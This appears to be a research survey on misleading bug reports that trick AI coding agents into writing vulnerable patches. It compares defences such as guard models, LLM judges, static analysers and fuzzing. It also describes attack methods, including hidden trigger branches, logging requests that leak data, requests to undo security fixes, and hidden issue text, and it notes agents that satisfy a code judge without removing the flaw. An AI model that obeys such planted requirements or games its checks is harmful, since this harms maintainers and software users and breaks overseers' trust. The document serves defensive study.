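Some attacks on language models contain strings of odd characters, like the comments INSEC adds to completion requests. A filter can look for such text by measuring its perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | earlier tokens) )

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token *w*ᵢ. Chen and colleagues used GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of SWExploit's issues, and the filter did worse than random guessing. A language model had blended the false details into each issue, which made the text more predictable than the original. Flagging unusually predictable text instead would beat chance, but it would also catch harmless issues that people wrote with a model's help.

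Filters for harmful content did no better. Chen and colleagues tried Detoxify, a detector of toxic comments, and it recognised almost none of the hostile issues. Its accuracy was 50% to 52% only because it let nearly everything through and about half of the test issues were harmless. Przymus and colleagues tested filters built to protect language models on 51 hostile reports. Meta's LlamaGuard flagged none, Meta's PromptGuard flagged three, and IBM's Granite Guardian flagged five. A request for a missing function or a complaint about a strict check contains nothing that these filters were designed to find.

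Chen and colleagues also tested rewording each issue before the agent read it. The share of correct patches that were vulnerable fell only from 80% to 76% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in mini-SWE-agent, and from 74% to 73% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording can break an attack that depends on exact characters, but it preserves the meaning of the text, including the attacker's request. It also lowered the share of bugs the agents fixed by two to three percentage points.

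A general-purpose language model can do better when asked whether an issue looks suspicious. Przymus and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models this way, with answers either in free text or in a fixed format. To measure false alarms, they ran the same filters on 100 real issues from the Requests project.

| Filter | Hostile reports flagged, of 51 | Real issues flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, free text | 24 | 3 |
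| o4-mini, fixed format | 18 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, free text | 12 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, fixed format | 10 | 2 |

The best filter caught 47% of the hostile reports. It flagged 8 of the 10 that targeted the test environment, but only 6 of the 14 meant to make the agent undo a security fix. GPT-4.1-mini with free text flagged real issues more often than hostile ones. Checking an issue with o4-mini cost about $0.003, a tiny fraction of the cost of running the agent.

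### What 62% accuracy means

Trad and colleagues asked four models to judge the issues in SWEADV. The models' average accuracy was 44.5% with a simple question and 62.3% with a prompt that listed warning signs, such as invented functions, weakened validation and behaviour hidden in error handling.

The study does not state how many of the issues were hostile, but its figures allow an estimate. It also reports F1, a score that takes account of both missed attacks and false alarms. If TP is the share of all cases that the judge correctly flags, and *A* is its accuracy, then

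F1 = 2 TP / (2 TP + 1 − *A*), so TP = F1 (1 − *A*) / (2 (1 − F1))

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with guidance has an accuracy of 0.660 and an F1 of 0.745, which implies that true positives make up about 50% of all the issues it judged. The results for all four judges are consistent with a test set of the 750 hostile issues and the 150 original ones. Flagging every issue in such a set would be 83% accurate, well above any of the judges.

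The judges are still much more useful than a rule that flags every issue, which would catch every attack but leave the project with no automatic repair. The same calculation implies that the guided judges caught about 55% of the hostile issues on average and flagged only about 1% to 3% of the harmless ones.

Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge on equal numbers of hostile and harmless cases. Its best F1 was 0.68, compared with 0.67 for flagging every case. Its accuracy was 60% to 71%, compared with 50% for flagging every case, so it could distinguish them to some extent. But judging from these figures, it flagged between a fifth and two fifths of the harmless cases.

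When Trad and colleagues gave SWExploit's issues to a newer judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with guidance, it was 98.5% accurate. However, they had rebuilt most of those issues from a common template, which may have made them easy to recognise. On SWEADV, the same judge was only 66.0% accurate.

### A warning to the agent

Peng and colleagues added a sentence to mini-SWE-agent's standing instructions telling it to avoid risky patterns and keep the code secure and private. With Kimi K2, the success rate of the information-exposure attack fell from 54.2% to 43.3%, still far above the 0.8% rate without an attack. With Qwen3-Coder, it fell from 19.0% to 17.9%, compared with 9.5% without an attack.

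The Qwen3-Coder rates correspond to 16 and 15 of 84 issues, so the warning changed the total by one. Kimi K2's total fell from 65 to 52 of 120, which could also be partly chance. The warning may have worked better against code injection, where Kimi K2's rate fell from 15.8% to 8.3%.

The instruction was very general. It did not tell the agent that an attacker might have written the issue, or that it should ignore requests unrelated to the bug. Agents already avoid most well-known dangerous code, and a reminder to write secure code gives them little reason to see an extra log entry as a problem. A more specific warning might work better, but Peng and colleagues did not test one.

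### Checks on the finished patch

CodeQL flagged none of the 51 patches from Przymus and colleagues' attacks. On SWEADV, Semgrep flagged 31.6% to 39.6% of the test-passing vulnerable patches, about three times as many as Bandit. Semgrep was much better at finding code that runs commands or rebuilds objects from untrusted data than at finding code that writes files to the wrong place or makes the program hang. The first two usually involve a recognisable dangerous call, while the others depend more on context.

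Trad and colleagues then gave language models the patch and the analysers' findings, and in a further test they added the issue. The table compares these checks with the judges that read only the issue. The share caught is an estimate from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

| Check on SWEADV | Average accuracy | Hostile cases caught | Accuracy of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue only, no guidance | 44.5% | 34% | 83% |
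| Issue only, with guidance | 62.3% | 55% | 83% |
| Static analysers | 39.4% | 24% | 80% |
| Patch and analysers' findings | 55.4% | 45% | 80% |
| Issue, patch and findings | 65.9% | 58% | 80% |
| Issue, patch and findings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.8% | 70% | 80% |

The figures for the patch checks are consistent with a test set that combines the successful attacks with the test-passing patches for the original issues. About 80% of these patches are vulnerable, so flagging every patch would be more accurate than even the best judge. As before, the judges' advantage is that they flag few harmless cases, at most about 10% in the combined test.

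Results in the combined test depend heavily on which model is the judge, with GPT-4o averaging 54.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaging 75.8%. All the judges are now older models, so current ones may do better.

GitHub Copilot's automatic review left security-related comments on 30 of Przymus and colleagues' 51 patches. Only one comment was high-confidence, and many of the others were in a low-confidence section that a reviewer has to open. If every security-related comment counts as a catch, Copilot and the best issue filter together stopped 35 of the 51 attacks (69%), but this assumes that a person reads the comments and acts on them. Przymus and colleagues do not report how often Copilot makes similar comments on harmless patches.

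### Why it helps to see the issue and the patch together

A judge that receives both the issue and the patch can check whether the added code serves the reported bug. With only the issue, it has to predict what the agent will write. The patch alone shows the dangerous code but not the bug the patch was meant to fix. In one SWEADV example, the bug is a wrong result in a calculation about mathematical models, and the patch also adds a helper that the calculation doesn't need, which runs a command taken from the machine's settings.

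The attacker can also use the issue to present the dangerous code as a requirement. A judge that only checks whether the patch meets the issue's requirements will then approve it. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) cites evidence that persuasive descriptions of a change bias language models that review its security. A judge therefore needs to compare the patch with the bug itself and treat the rest of the issue as suspect.

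Trad and colleagues examined 600 cases in which the combined check missed an attack. They used GPT-5.4 to sort the judges' explanations, then checked a sample by hand. In 359 cases (60%), the judge accepted the payload as part of an ordinary bug fix or feature. In one of these, the judge accepted a reasonable option for skipping checks and overlooked code in the same patch that wrote hashes of secret settings to disk.

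In another 161 cases (27%), the judge found no explicit sign of malicious intent. This is a poor reason to approve a patch, since attackers rarely state their intentions and the code is equally dangerous if the reporter meant well. The judges were instructed to assess whether a request was adversarial, which may have encouraged this mistake. They could avoid the question of intent by checking whether the patch adds a dangerous ability that the bug fix does not need.

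The remaining explanations were less common. Judges treated the payload as a security or auditing feature in 21 cases, bad engineering in 19 and routine infrastructure in 17. They called the evidence too weak in 18 cases and the case ambiguous in five. The researchers took ten misses from every combination of judge, repair model and attack type, so a judge that rarely missed attacks contributes as many cases to these counts as one that often did. The explanations may also differ from what led the judge to its verdict.

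### When one issue in a thousand is hostile

Most issues on a real project are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose that one issue in a thousand is hostile and that a project uses Przymus and colleagues' best filter, which caught 47% of hostile reports and flagged 3% of real issues. The chance that a flagged issue is hostile is

(0.001 × 0.47) / (0.001 × 0.47 + 0.999 × 0.03) ≈ 1.5%

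Out of 10,000 issues, ten are hostile. The filter flags about five of them and about 300 harmless ones, so a maintainer would look at roughly 65 flagged issues for each real attack caught. The 3% false alarm rate is based on only three false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 8%. The filter could therefore flag as few as 60 harmless issues or as many as 850.

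Accuracy is almost meaningless when attacks are this rare, because a rule that flags nothing would be 99.9% accurate, while the filter would be about 97% accurate. A project with 1,000 issues a year may be able to tolerate 30 false alarms. The more serious problem is that about half of the attacks still reach the agent.

### Running the new code

Chen and colleagues proposed several defences against SWExploit's hidden branches but tested none of them. One is to require tests for every new branch. The project's existing tests never enter the hidden branch, so a tool that records which lines the tests run would show that it is untested. This defence would not expose an extra log entry, which has no branch of its own.

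It also matters who writes the new tests. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes generators that write tests for changed lines and accept only those that pass on the current code. Such a test could execute the hidden branch and record the payload's behaviour as correct.

Fuzzing, another of the proposals, runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Random inputs are unlikely to trigger a branch that requires a particular string, since there are 26¹¹, or about 3.7 million billion, strings of just eleven lower-case letters. However, the patch has to contain the string or some way of checking for it, so a tester that reads the new code has a much better chance of triggering the branch.

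*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests a system of this kind called FALCON. A language model writes hostile inputs for each function that a patch changes. The system runs them and records the program's behaviour, including its outputs, errors and side effects. Fixed rules then decide whether that behaviour is a security violation, and a language model decides unclear cases. GPT-5.2 was 88.0% accurate when it judged such records and 61.2% accurate when it judged the source code.

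Le and colleagues added FALCON to three coding agents and let it send problems back for up to five rounds of repair. On 186 tasks in real Python projects, the share of patches that passed the security tests rose by 3.2 to 5.0 percentage points, depending on the model. Even the best model averaged only 25.3% across the three agents. The gains were much larger on short programming tasks, where the share of GPT-5.4-mini's programs that both worked and were secure rose from 61.3% to 86.6%.

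On the short tasks, when the model revised its programs to satisfy a judge that only read code, the judge rated 16 percentage points more of them secure, but the independent tests showed no improvement. An agent that keeps editing until a judge approves may therefore learn to satisfy the judge without removing the flaw.

*P2Patch* (Tayebi, 2026) uses one agent to repair a known vulnerability and another to attack the result. This scored 84.7% on one set of held-out attacks, compared with 78.1% for a single repair by Claude Code. The attacking agent has a known type of flaw to look for, but a project checking an ordinary bug fix does not.

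*DeepDiff* (2026) compares the patched program with the original on inputs where the repair should change nothing. The original program is always available to supply the expected output, so nobody has to specify it. This comparison could reveal a payload that affects ordinary inputs, but it would miss a hidden branch that none of the inputs triggers. None of these methods that run the code was tested on misleading bug reports, so it is unclear how many such attacks they would stop.

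### Tracking untrusted input

Taint tracking follows data from an untrusted source to an operation where it could do harm. Researchers have used it to follow data from the issue through the agent, and to follow data through the program that the agent has changed.

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) presents TaintAWI, a tool that finds automated workflows in which a stranger's text reaches an agent's prompt or a sensitive later step. A project can use it to learn whether it is exposed. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) reconstructs attacks after they happen. In one case, hidden text in an issue made SWE-agent add a delay of 10,000 seconds to a program, and an analyst traced the issue's text to the command that applied the patch. But every repair depends on the text of its issue, so harmless text takes the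 same path, and tracing that path cannot show which patches are dangerous.

Chen and colleagues propose tracking how data flows from the patched program's inputs to its dangerous operations. Static analysers already do some of this. The payloads in SWEADV read their harmful input from settings on the machine, so a tracker would catch them only if it treated those settings as untrusted.

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, used a simpler form of tracking that raises a patch's risk score when untrusted input and a dangerous call appear together. They used this score and Bandit to select patches for manual review, and confirmed 170 that passed the available checks but were insecure. None of the tasks contained hostile issues. They reviewed only the patches the tools flagged, so the study does not measure how many insecure patches this kind of tracking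 misses.

### Limits on who can start the agent

Copilot's agent only takes work from people with write access. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* adds that the agent ignores comments from anyone else, and that its draft pull requests need approval from someone with write access before automated workflows run. The approval step gives a person a chance to stop code that attacks the test environment. Neither the project's tests nor CodeQL caught such code in Przymus and colleagues' experiments.

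These rules do not depend on recognising hostile text, so an attacker cannot defeat them directly with better wording. But a maintainer can still assign a stranger's issue to the agent, as in Trail of Bits' demonstration, and the protection then depends on how carefully the maintainer reads the issue. The studies of misleading bug reports did not measure how often maintainers would assign such an issue to an agent.

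### Human reviewers

The two experts in Przymus and colleagues' study thought careful readers could catch most of the hostile reports, but the experts knew what to look for. Developers at work may not be thinking about security. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 developers using AI coding assistants. None mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two noticed security problems without being told to look for them, although most said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code.

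*SeRe* (2026) cites three earlier studies of code review. In one, only 1% of review comments on the Chromium browser concerned security. In another, reviewers often missed cross-site scripting and SQL injection. The third, which covered 3,126 open-source projects, linked thorough review to fewer vulnerabilities, while the number of reviewers made little difference.

Automatic checks could direct reviewers to the riskiest changes, but only if most of the warnings are relevant. In a study that *SeRe* cites, combining several static analysers found more vulnerabilities, but 76% of the warnings were irrelevant. Patches can also be too long for most reviewers to check closely. Those that Chen and colleagues examined averaged 764 lines, and the longest had 19,702. However, a maintainer can refuse a patch that is far longer than the reported bug seems to require.

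## How misleading a repair agent differs from earlier attacks

Misleading a repair agent requires much less access than poisoning a model, but the resulting code has to meet more conditions. The table compares the typical form of each attack.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Does it change the model? | Whom one attack can reach | How long it lasts | What the output must do | Who must fail to notice |
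|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Files that a developer collects for training | Yes | Everyone who uses the model and meets the trigger | Until the developer repairs or replaces the model | Contain the payload when the trigger is present and look normal otherwise | The model's developer, then the programmer who accepts the code |
| Altered copy of an open-weight model | The weights and a place to publish them | Yes | Everyone who runs the copy | As long as they keep using it | Carry out the payload when the trigger is present and do other tasks well | The people who choose and test the copy |
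| Poisoned search tool | The search model and a few examples in its collection | Only the search model | Everyone who uses the tool with that collection | Until someone replaces the tool or removes the examples | Contain a weakness when the request has the chosen word | The tool's users |
| Hostile user | Their own conversation | No | Nobody else, unless the user passes the code on | One conversation | Do the harm or contain the weakness that the user wants | Nobody, though any filter has to miss it |
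| Comment added by an editor plug-in | The plug-in | No | Everyone who installs it | Until they remove it | Contain the chosen weakness while other completions stay useful | The programmer |
| Text or code planted in a project | A file that the project accepts or that people download | No | Everyone whose agent works with the file | Until someone removes the file | Cause the harm without spoiling the user's task | The maintainers who accept the file and the agent's user |
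| Misleading bug report | The text of an issue | No | One project, then everyone who runs its software | The report usually works once, but the flaw stays until someone fixes it | Fix the bug, pass the tests and contain the vulnerability | Whoever gives the agent the issue and whoever reviews the patch |

A misleading bug report affects one project at a time, whereas a backdoored model can affect thousands. But if the project is open source, the attacker can read the merged patch and see exactly where the flaw is, while an attacker who backdoors a model may never learn which projects accepted the payload. Przymus and colleagues add that the flaw can spread to other software through package registries, and that an attacker can target many projects at once with little effort.

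The text of an issue can also stay online after the bug is fixed. In November 2026, 34 of the 43 hidden attacks catalogued in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* were still online and unchanged, some in issues that maintainers had closed. An agent that searches a project's old issues would still receive them. A visible requirement in a closed bug report probably matters less, since nobody is likely to ask an agent to fix that bug again.

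### The patch has to work

Attacks on completion models also have to preserve ordinary behaviour, but only on average. A poisoned model can lose a little accuracy without anyone noticing. In Chen and colleagues' formula for SWExploit, the patched program has to produce the expected output on every test, so a single failure can stop the attack.

The same requirement also helps the attacker in some ways. A maintainer who rejects a vulnerable patch still has a bug to fix, whereas a programmer who rejects an insecure completion loses only a few seconds. The tests also cover a limited set of inputs, and in an open-source project the attacker can read most of them in advance.

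Some misleading reports don't have to meet this requirement in full. Przymus and colleagues' reports describe no real bug, so the patch only has to avoid breaking too many existing tests. Most of RedCodeAgent's requests differ even more from the bug-report attack, because the hostile user only wants the program to cause harm.

### The agent decides how to write the flaw

In most poisoning attacks, the model reproduces code that the attacker wrote. A bug report only describes what the attacker wants, and the agent chooses the file, the surrounding code and often the exact form of the vulnerability. The attacker therefore can't be sure that the flaw will work. The agent may write a function that nothing calls, or put the unsafe code where no visitor can reach it, as happened in the session that Peng and colleagues print in full.

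Because of this uncertainty, SWExploit revises an issue by checking whether anything calls the payload, without trying to trigger it. Trad and colleagues give the agent less freedom, since their instructions for writing each issue specify the function to change and the helper to add.

The agent's freedom can help the attacker too. The agent has read the project and can fit the vulnerable code to it, which is the hardest part of planting a useful vulnerability through poisoned data. Each patch may also look different, so a filter that searches for one known payload could miss most of them.

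### When the hostile text is the task

An indirect prompt injection is an attack that plants instructions in material a model will read. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and the page contains a command to send the user's files to a stranger. The task came from the user and the page is only material to work on, so the agent can ignore every command on the page and still write a good summary.

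The usual defence builds on this separation between instructions and data. Przymus and colleagues mention two examples. CaMeL, a Google system, keeps the program's own instructions separate from outside data. AlignmentCheck checks whether an agent's steps still serve the user's original goal.

When a maintainer tells an agent to resolve an issue, there is no obvious line between the instructions it should follow and the text it should treat only as information. The instruction comes from the maintainer, but the issue contains nearly everything the agent needs to know, including what is broken and what should happen instead. If the agent ignored every requirement in the issue, it often couldn't fix the bug. A monitor that compares the agent's steps with the goal of resolving the issue would be using a goal that the attacker helped to write.

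The project could let the agent accept the part of a stranger's issue that describes what went wrong, but take requirements only from maintainers. This rule would exclude Peng and colleagues' advice to log more information, but not SWExploit's false error messages, which give no instructions. The messages suggest that the program lacks a function, and the agent concludes that it should add one. The rule would also make the agent useless for strangers' feature requests, which consist almost entirely of requirements.

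Separation still helps against harm outside the patch. No bug report, however worded, should give an agent permission to read secrets or send data to a stranger. Many of the hidden attacks on GitHub tried to steal secrets, and an agent without access to secrets could not have leaked them. But an agent cannot fix anything without permission to change the project's code.

One of the GitHub attacks shows the difficulty. The owner of a small game bot used a coding agent to implement feature requests, which the bot posted as issues on behalf of its users. One request described a new command and added, in hidden text, that using it should secretly award the requester a million points. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* notes that the attack needs no technical exploit, only an agent that treats a user's request as a specification. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in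 which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

The same study replayed all 43 attacks on five current models. Four never carried out a hidden instruction, and the fifth, the small GPT-5.6 Luna, carried out eight. None of those eight was a side job such as the game bot's request. But each model gave only one response, and a coding agent usually starts by reading files, so the test could not show whether a model would have written the secret reward later. It also could not show how these models treat a visible requirement that looks like part of a repair.

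An attacker who writes an issue has another advantage over one who plants a file, because they choose the agent's task and don't have to hope that someone else makes the right request. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put code that leaks a secret into the test or configuration files of 20 real projects, then gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, various tasks in those projects. The secret leaked in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the tests, but in only 8.6% when the user asked it to fix a bug. Zhu and colleagues explain that an agent fixing a bug reads and edits files more selectively, so it is less likely to run the poisoned one.

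### Whether earlier attacks carry over

Chen and colleagues argue that earlier attacks are hard to apply to repair agents. They say that training-time attacks need access that is rare in practice, and that prompt-based attacks often depend on manual work and a single exchange. An attack on a repair agent must also preserve the program's function. They add that agents' structured way of working makes them more robust to existing methods.

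The claim about training access is too broad for public code, partly because an attacker may need to poison very little data. Aghakhani and colleagues' attacks worked with 0.1% of the training files poisoned, Lee and colleagues' with 0.2% of the examples poisoned, and Souly and colleagues' simple backdoor with about 250 poisoned documents.

Results for agents support the claim better. With small amounts of poisoned data, Hu and colleagues' backdoor rarely appeared, and the one in *Kerkoporta* never worked on unfamiliar projects. Nobody has yet shown that an outsider can publish poisoned data that makes a repair agent consistently write vulnerabilities that fit the surrounding code.

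If attackers rarely have the access they need, such an attack would be hard to start, but it could still work on agents. An agent built on a backdoored model has the same backdoor. *Kerkoporta* demonstrated this with three coding agents, although the success rate varied widely between them.

The description of prompt attacks as manual and single-turn was already out of date. INSEC searches for its comment automatically, RedCoder runs conversations of up to five turns, and RedCodeAgent can take 35 steps to revise a request. Chen and colleagues themselves use an adapted RedCodeAgent for comparison.

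RedCoder and RedCodeAgent use each answer to choose the next message, while a stranger who posts a bug report usually sees nothing until the patch appears. SWExploit gets around this obstacle by testing attacks beforehand on the victim's agent, and Trad and colleagues test theirs on another model. Peng and colleagues do neither, but their manual, single-message attack still worked well for exposing information, so an attack on a repair agent can work without automation or further turns.

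The need to preserve function is the strongest part of the argument, but it is not new. *Usability as a Weapon* counts an attack as successful only if the program still works, and INSEC's designers measured how well the engine completed ordinary code. The repair setting adds an existing project with its own tests, which the attacker normally can't change.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that an agent's structure offers little protection from SWExploit. With Claude Sonnet 4, the attack added a payload that other code called in 79% of attempts on mini-SWE-agent, 83% on SWE-agent and 70% on ExpeRepair.

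### Whether the older attacks had a fair trial

The main experimental support for the argument is a comparison between SWExploit and three adapted attacks. To adapt the attack by Przymus and colleagues, Chen and colleagues had a language model revise the original bug reports to request vulnerable code. For RedCodeAgent, they replaced the coding prompts with bug reports and required the patches to pass the tests. The third attack was by Peng and colleagues. The table averages the published results over all 12 agent-model pairs.

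| Attack | Bugs fixed | Payload flagged and called |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | – |
| Peng and colleagues' advice | 30.8% | 2.9% |
| SWExploit | 30.5% | 76.2% |
| Adapted attack by Przymus and colleagues | 24.7% | 3.3% |
| Adapted RedCodeAgent | 13.7% | 2.1% |

The RedCodeAgent row is doubtful because its published rates appear to contain an error. Taken at face value, the figures partly support the claim about function. The agents fixed clearly fewer bugs under two of the adapted attacks. Chen and colleagues explain that these attacks altered the original description and made the bug harder to understand. But the simplest attack, which only adds advice to the end of the issue, preserved function as well as SWExploit did.

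The larger gap is in the last column. Much of it probably arises because the older attacks often left the payload uncalled, while SWExploit finds a place in the program from which to call it. When the researchers removed what appears to be this step, SWExploit's success rate with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in mini-SWE-agent fell from 77% to 1%. All three adapted attacks also scored 1% with that agent and model.

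A fairer comparison would have given the older attacks the same place for the payload and the same ten chances to revise the issue, and let them keep the payloads that suited them. Peng and colleagues had the most success with a request for extra logging, and nearly all of Przymus and colleagues' requests to undo a security fix worked, but the main comparison used code that runs commands.

SWExploit was also less effective when Trad and colleagues partly reconstructed its issues and tested them on other models. An attack can therefore become less effective in a new setting, even if the target is still a repair agent. The evidence supports the conclusion that earlier attacks need changes before they work well on repair agents, which is narrower than the conclusion Chen and colleagues draw. It remains unclear how well the changed attacks would work.

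### What the attack inherits

Misleading bug reports keep several features of earlier attacks. In SWExploit and SWEADV, the attacker fixes the payload in advance, as in most data poisoning. SWExploit also inherits the structure of a backdoor. A backdoored model *F* gives the correct output *y* on an ordinary input *x* but the attacker's output on a triggered one:

*F*(*x*) = *y* and *F*(*T*(*x*)) = *r*(*y*)

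SWExploit asks the same of the patched program:

*E*(*C* ⊕ *p*, *x*) = *y* and *E*(*C* ⊕ *p*, *x*ₐ) = *y*ₐ

This attack leaves the model unmodified, and its trigger is an input to the software the model has repaired. Chen and colleagues tried four strings as the trigger, and with each one, between 79% and 85% of patches contained a payload that other code called, so the choice of string seems to have little effect on the agent.

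Both attacks require normal behaviour elsewhere, because people would otherwise notice the fault before the attacker could use it. The fault doesn't always need a special input to trigger it. An extra log entry, for example, exposes information every time the code runs.

A misleading issue also resembles an adversarial example, the other main type of attack in the survey by Chen and colleagues. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, such as a renamed variable, that misleads a model without significantly altering the meaning. The SWExploit study reports a similarity above 0.93 between the original and altered issues, based on numerical representations of the texts. But a short extra requirement can change what the issue asks for and still leave this score high. An agent that adds the requested function is wrong to trust the issue, though it may have understood it correctly.

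### Hard cases

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* counts text as an attack if its purpose is to turn somebody else's agent against them. By this definition, the same sentence can be an attack when an outsider writes it and a normal setting when the project's owner does, although the author's identity does not settle the question. It also helps to classify the cases below by whether the attacker has interfered with the model, the task or the project's files.

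If an issue contains the trigger of a backdoored model, the original attack was on the model. If the attacker posts the trigger to set off the backdoor, the issue is also part of an attack on the project, but it does not mislead the agent as SWExploit does. Given the same text, a clean model could write a safe patch. The trigger might also be something that honest people write, such as a file path in an error message. In that case, the person reporting the bug is not attacking anyone, and a filter that looks for suspicious requirements would find none.

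An honest developer might instead unknowingly paste insecure advice into an issue. The developer is not attacking the project, because they aren't trying to harm it. If somebody put the advice on a website hoping that people would copy it, that person is attacking the projects that receive it. If the website was just wrong, there is no attack. The success rates that Peng and colleagues measured are just as relevant when the bad advice is an accident, because the agent reads the same words.

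A maintainer who knowingly asks for an unsafe feature has the right to make that decision. A tool for system administrators may need to run commands, for example. The request is not an attack on the project, though a good agent should point out the risk. It becomes an attack on the project if a thief has taken over the maintainer's account, or an attack on the software's users if the maintainer is hiding a backdoor from them. The definition in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* does not quite cover the hidden backdoor, because it concerns attacks on other people's agents and the maintainer is using their own. The study does include a similar betrayal of trust, in which a project's lead developer hid a message in its introductory file telling visitors' AI systems to buy a cryptocurrency token.

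An agent may be able to undo a security fix without writing new code. In Przymus and colleagues' Django example, it only had to delete a check. "Payload" usually refers to something the attacker wants added, and here the attacker wants code removed, but the attacker has still chosen the vulnerability in advance. The request is an attack on the project if its author wants the vulnerability back, but a user whose legitimate pages the check rejects could post the same complaint in good faith. Maintainers might then decide to loosen the check in a safer way.

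Defences that search a patch for dangerous additions are poorly suited to this case. Przymus and colleagues suggest giving agents project rules, such as never reverting the fix for a known vulnerability. A project could enforce such a rule by comparing each patch with its past security fixes, without judging why someone wants the change. The rule would also cover vague requests, which matter because Przymus and colleagues found that even a barely justified request to revert recent changes could produce a plausible patch.

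Finally, an attacker could still attack the project through its files, by putting the same sentence in a code comment instead of the issue. Someone would have to accept the comment, but it could then affect every agent that reads the file, including agents run by people who copy the project. The agent's task would come from elsewhere, so it could ignore the comment and still fix the bug. Separating instructions from data therefore makes sense here, although some comments contain conventions that the agent should follow.

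A comment on an issue falls between the two. It may clarify the bug, so the agent can't always ignore it, but a project can decide whose comments the agent reads. Copilot's agent ignores comments from people without write access. None of the four bug-report studies placed the same sentence in both the issue and a comment, so they do not show how much position alone affects the agent's behavior.
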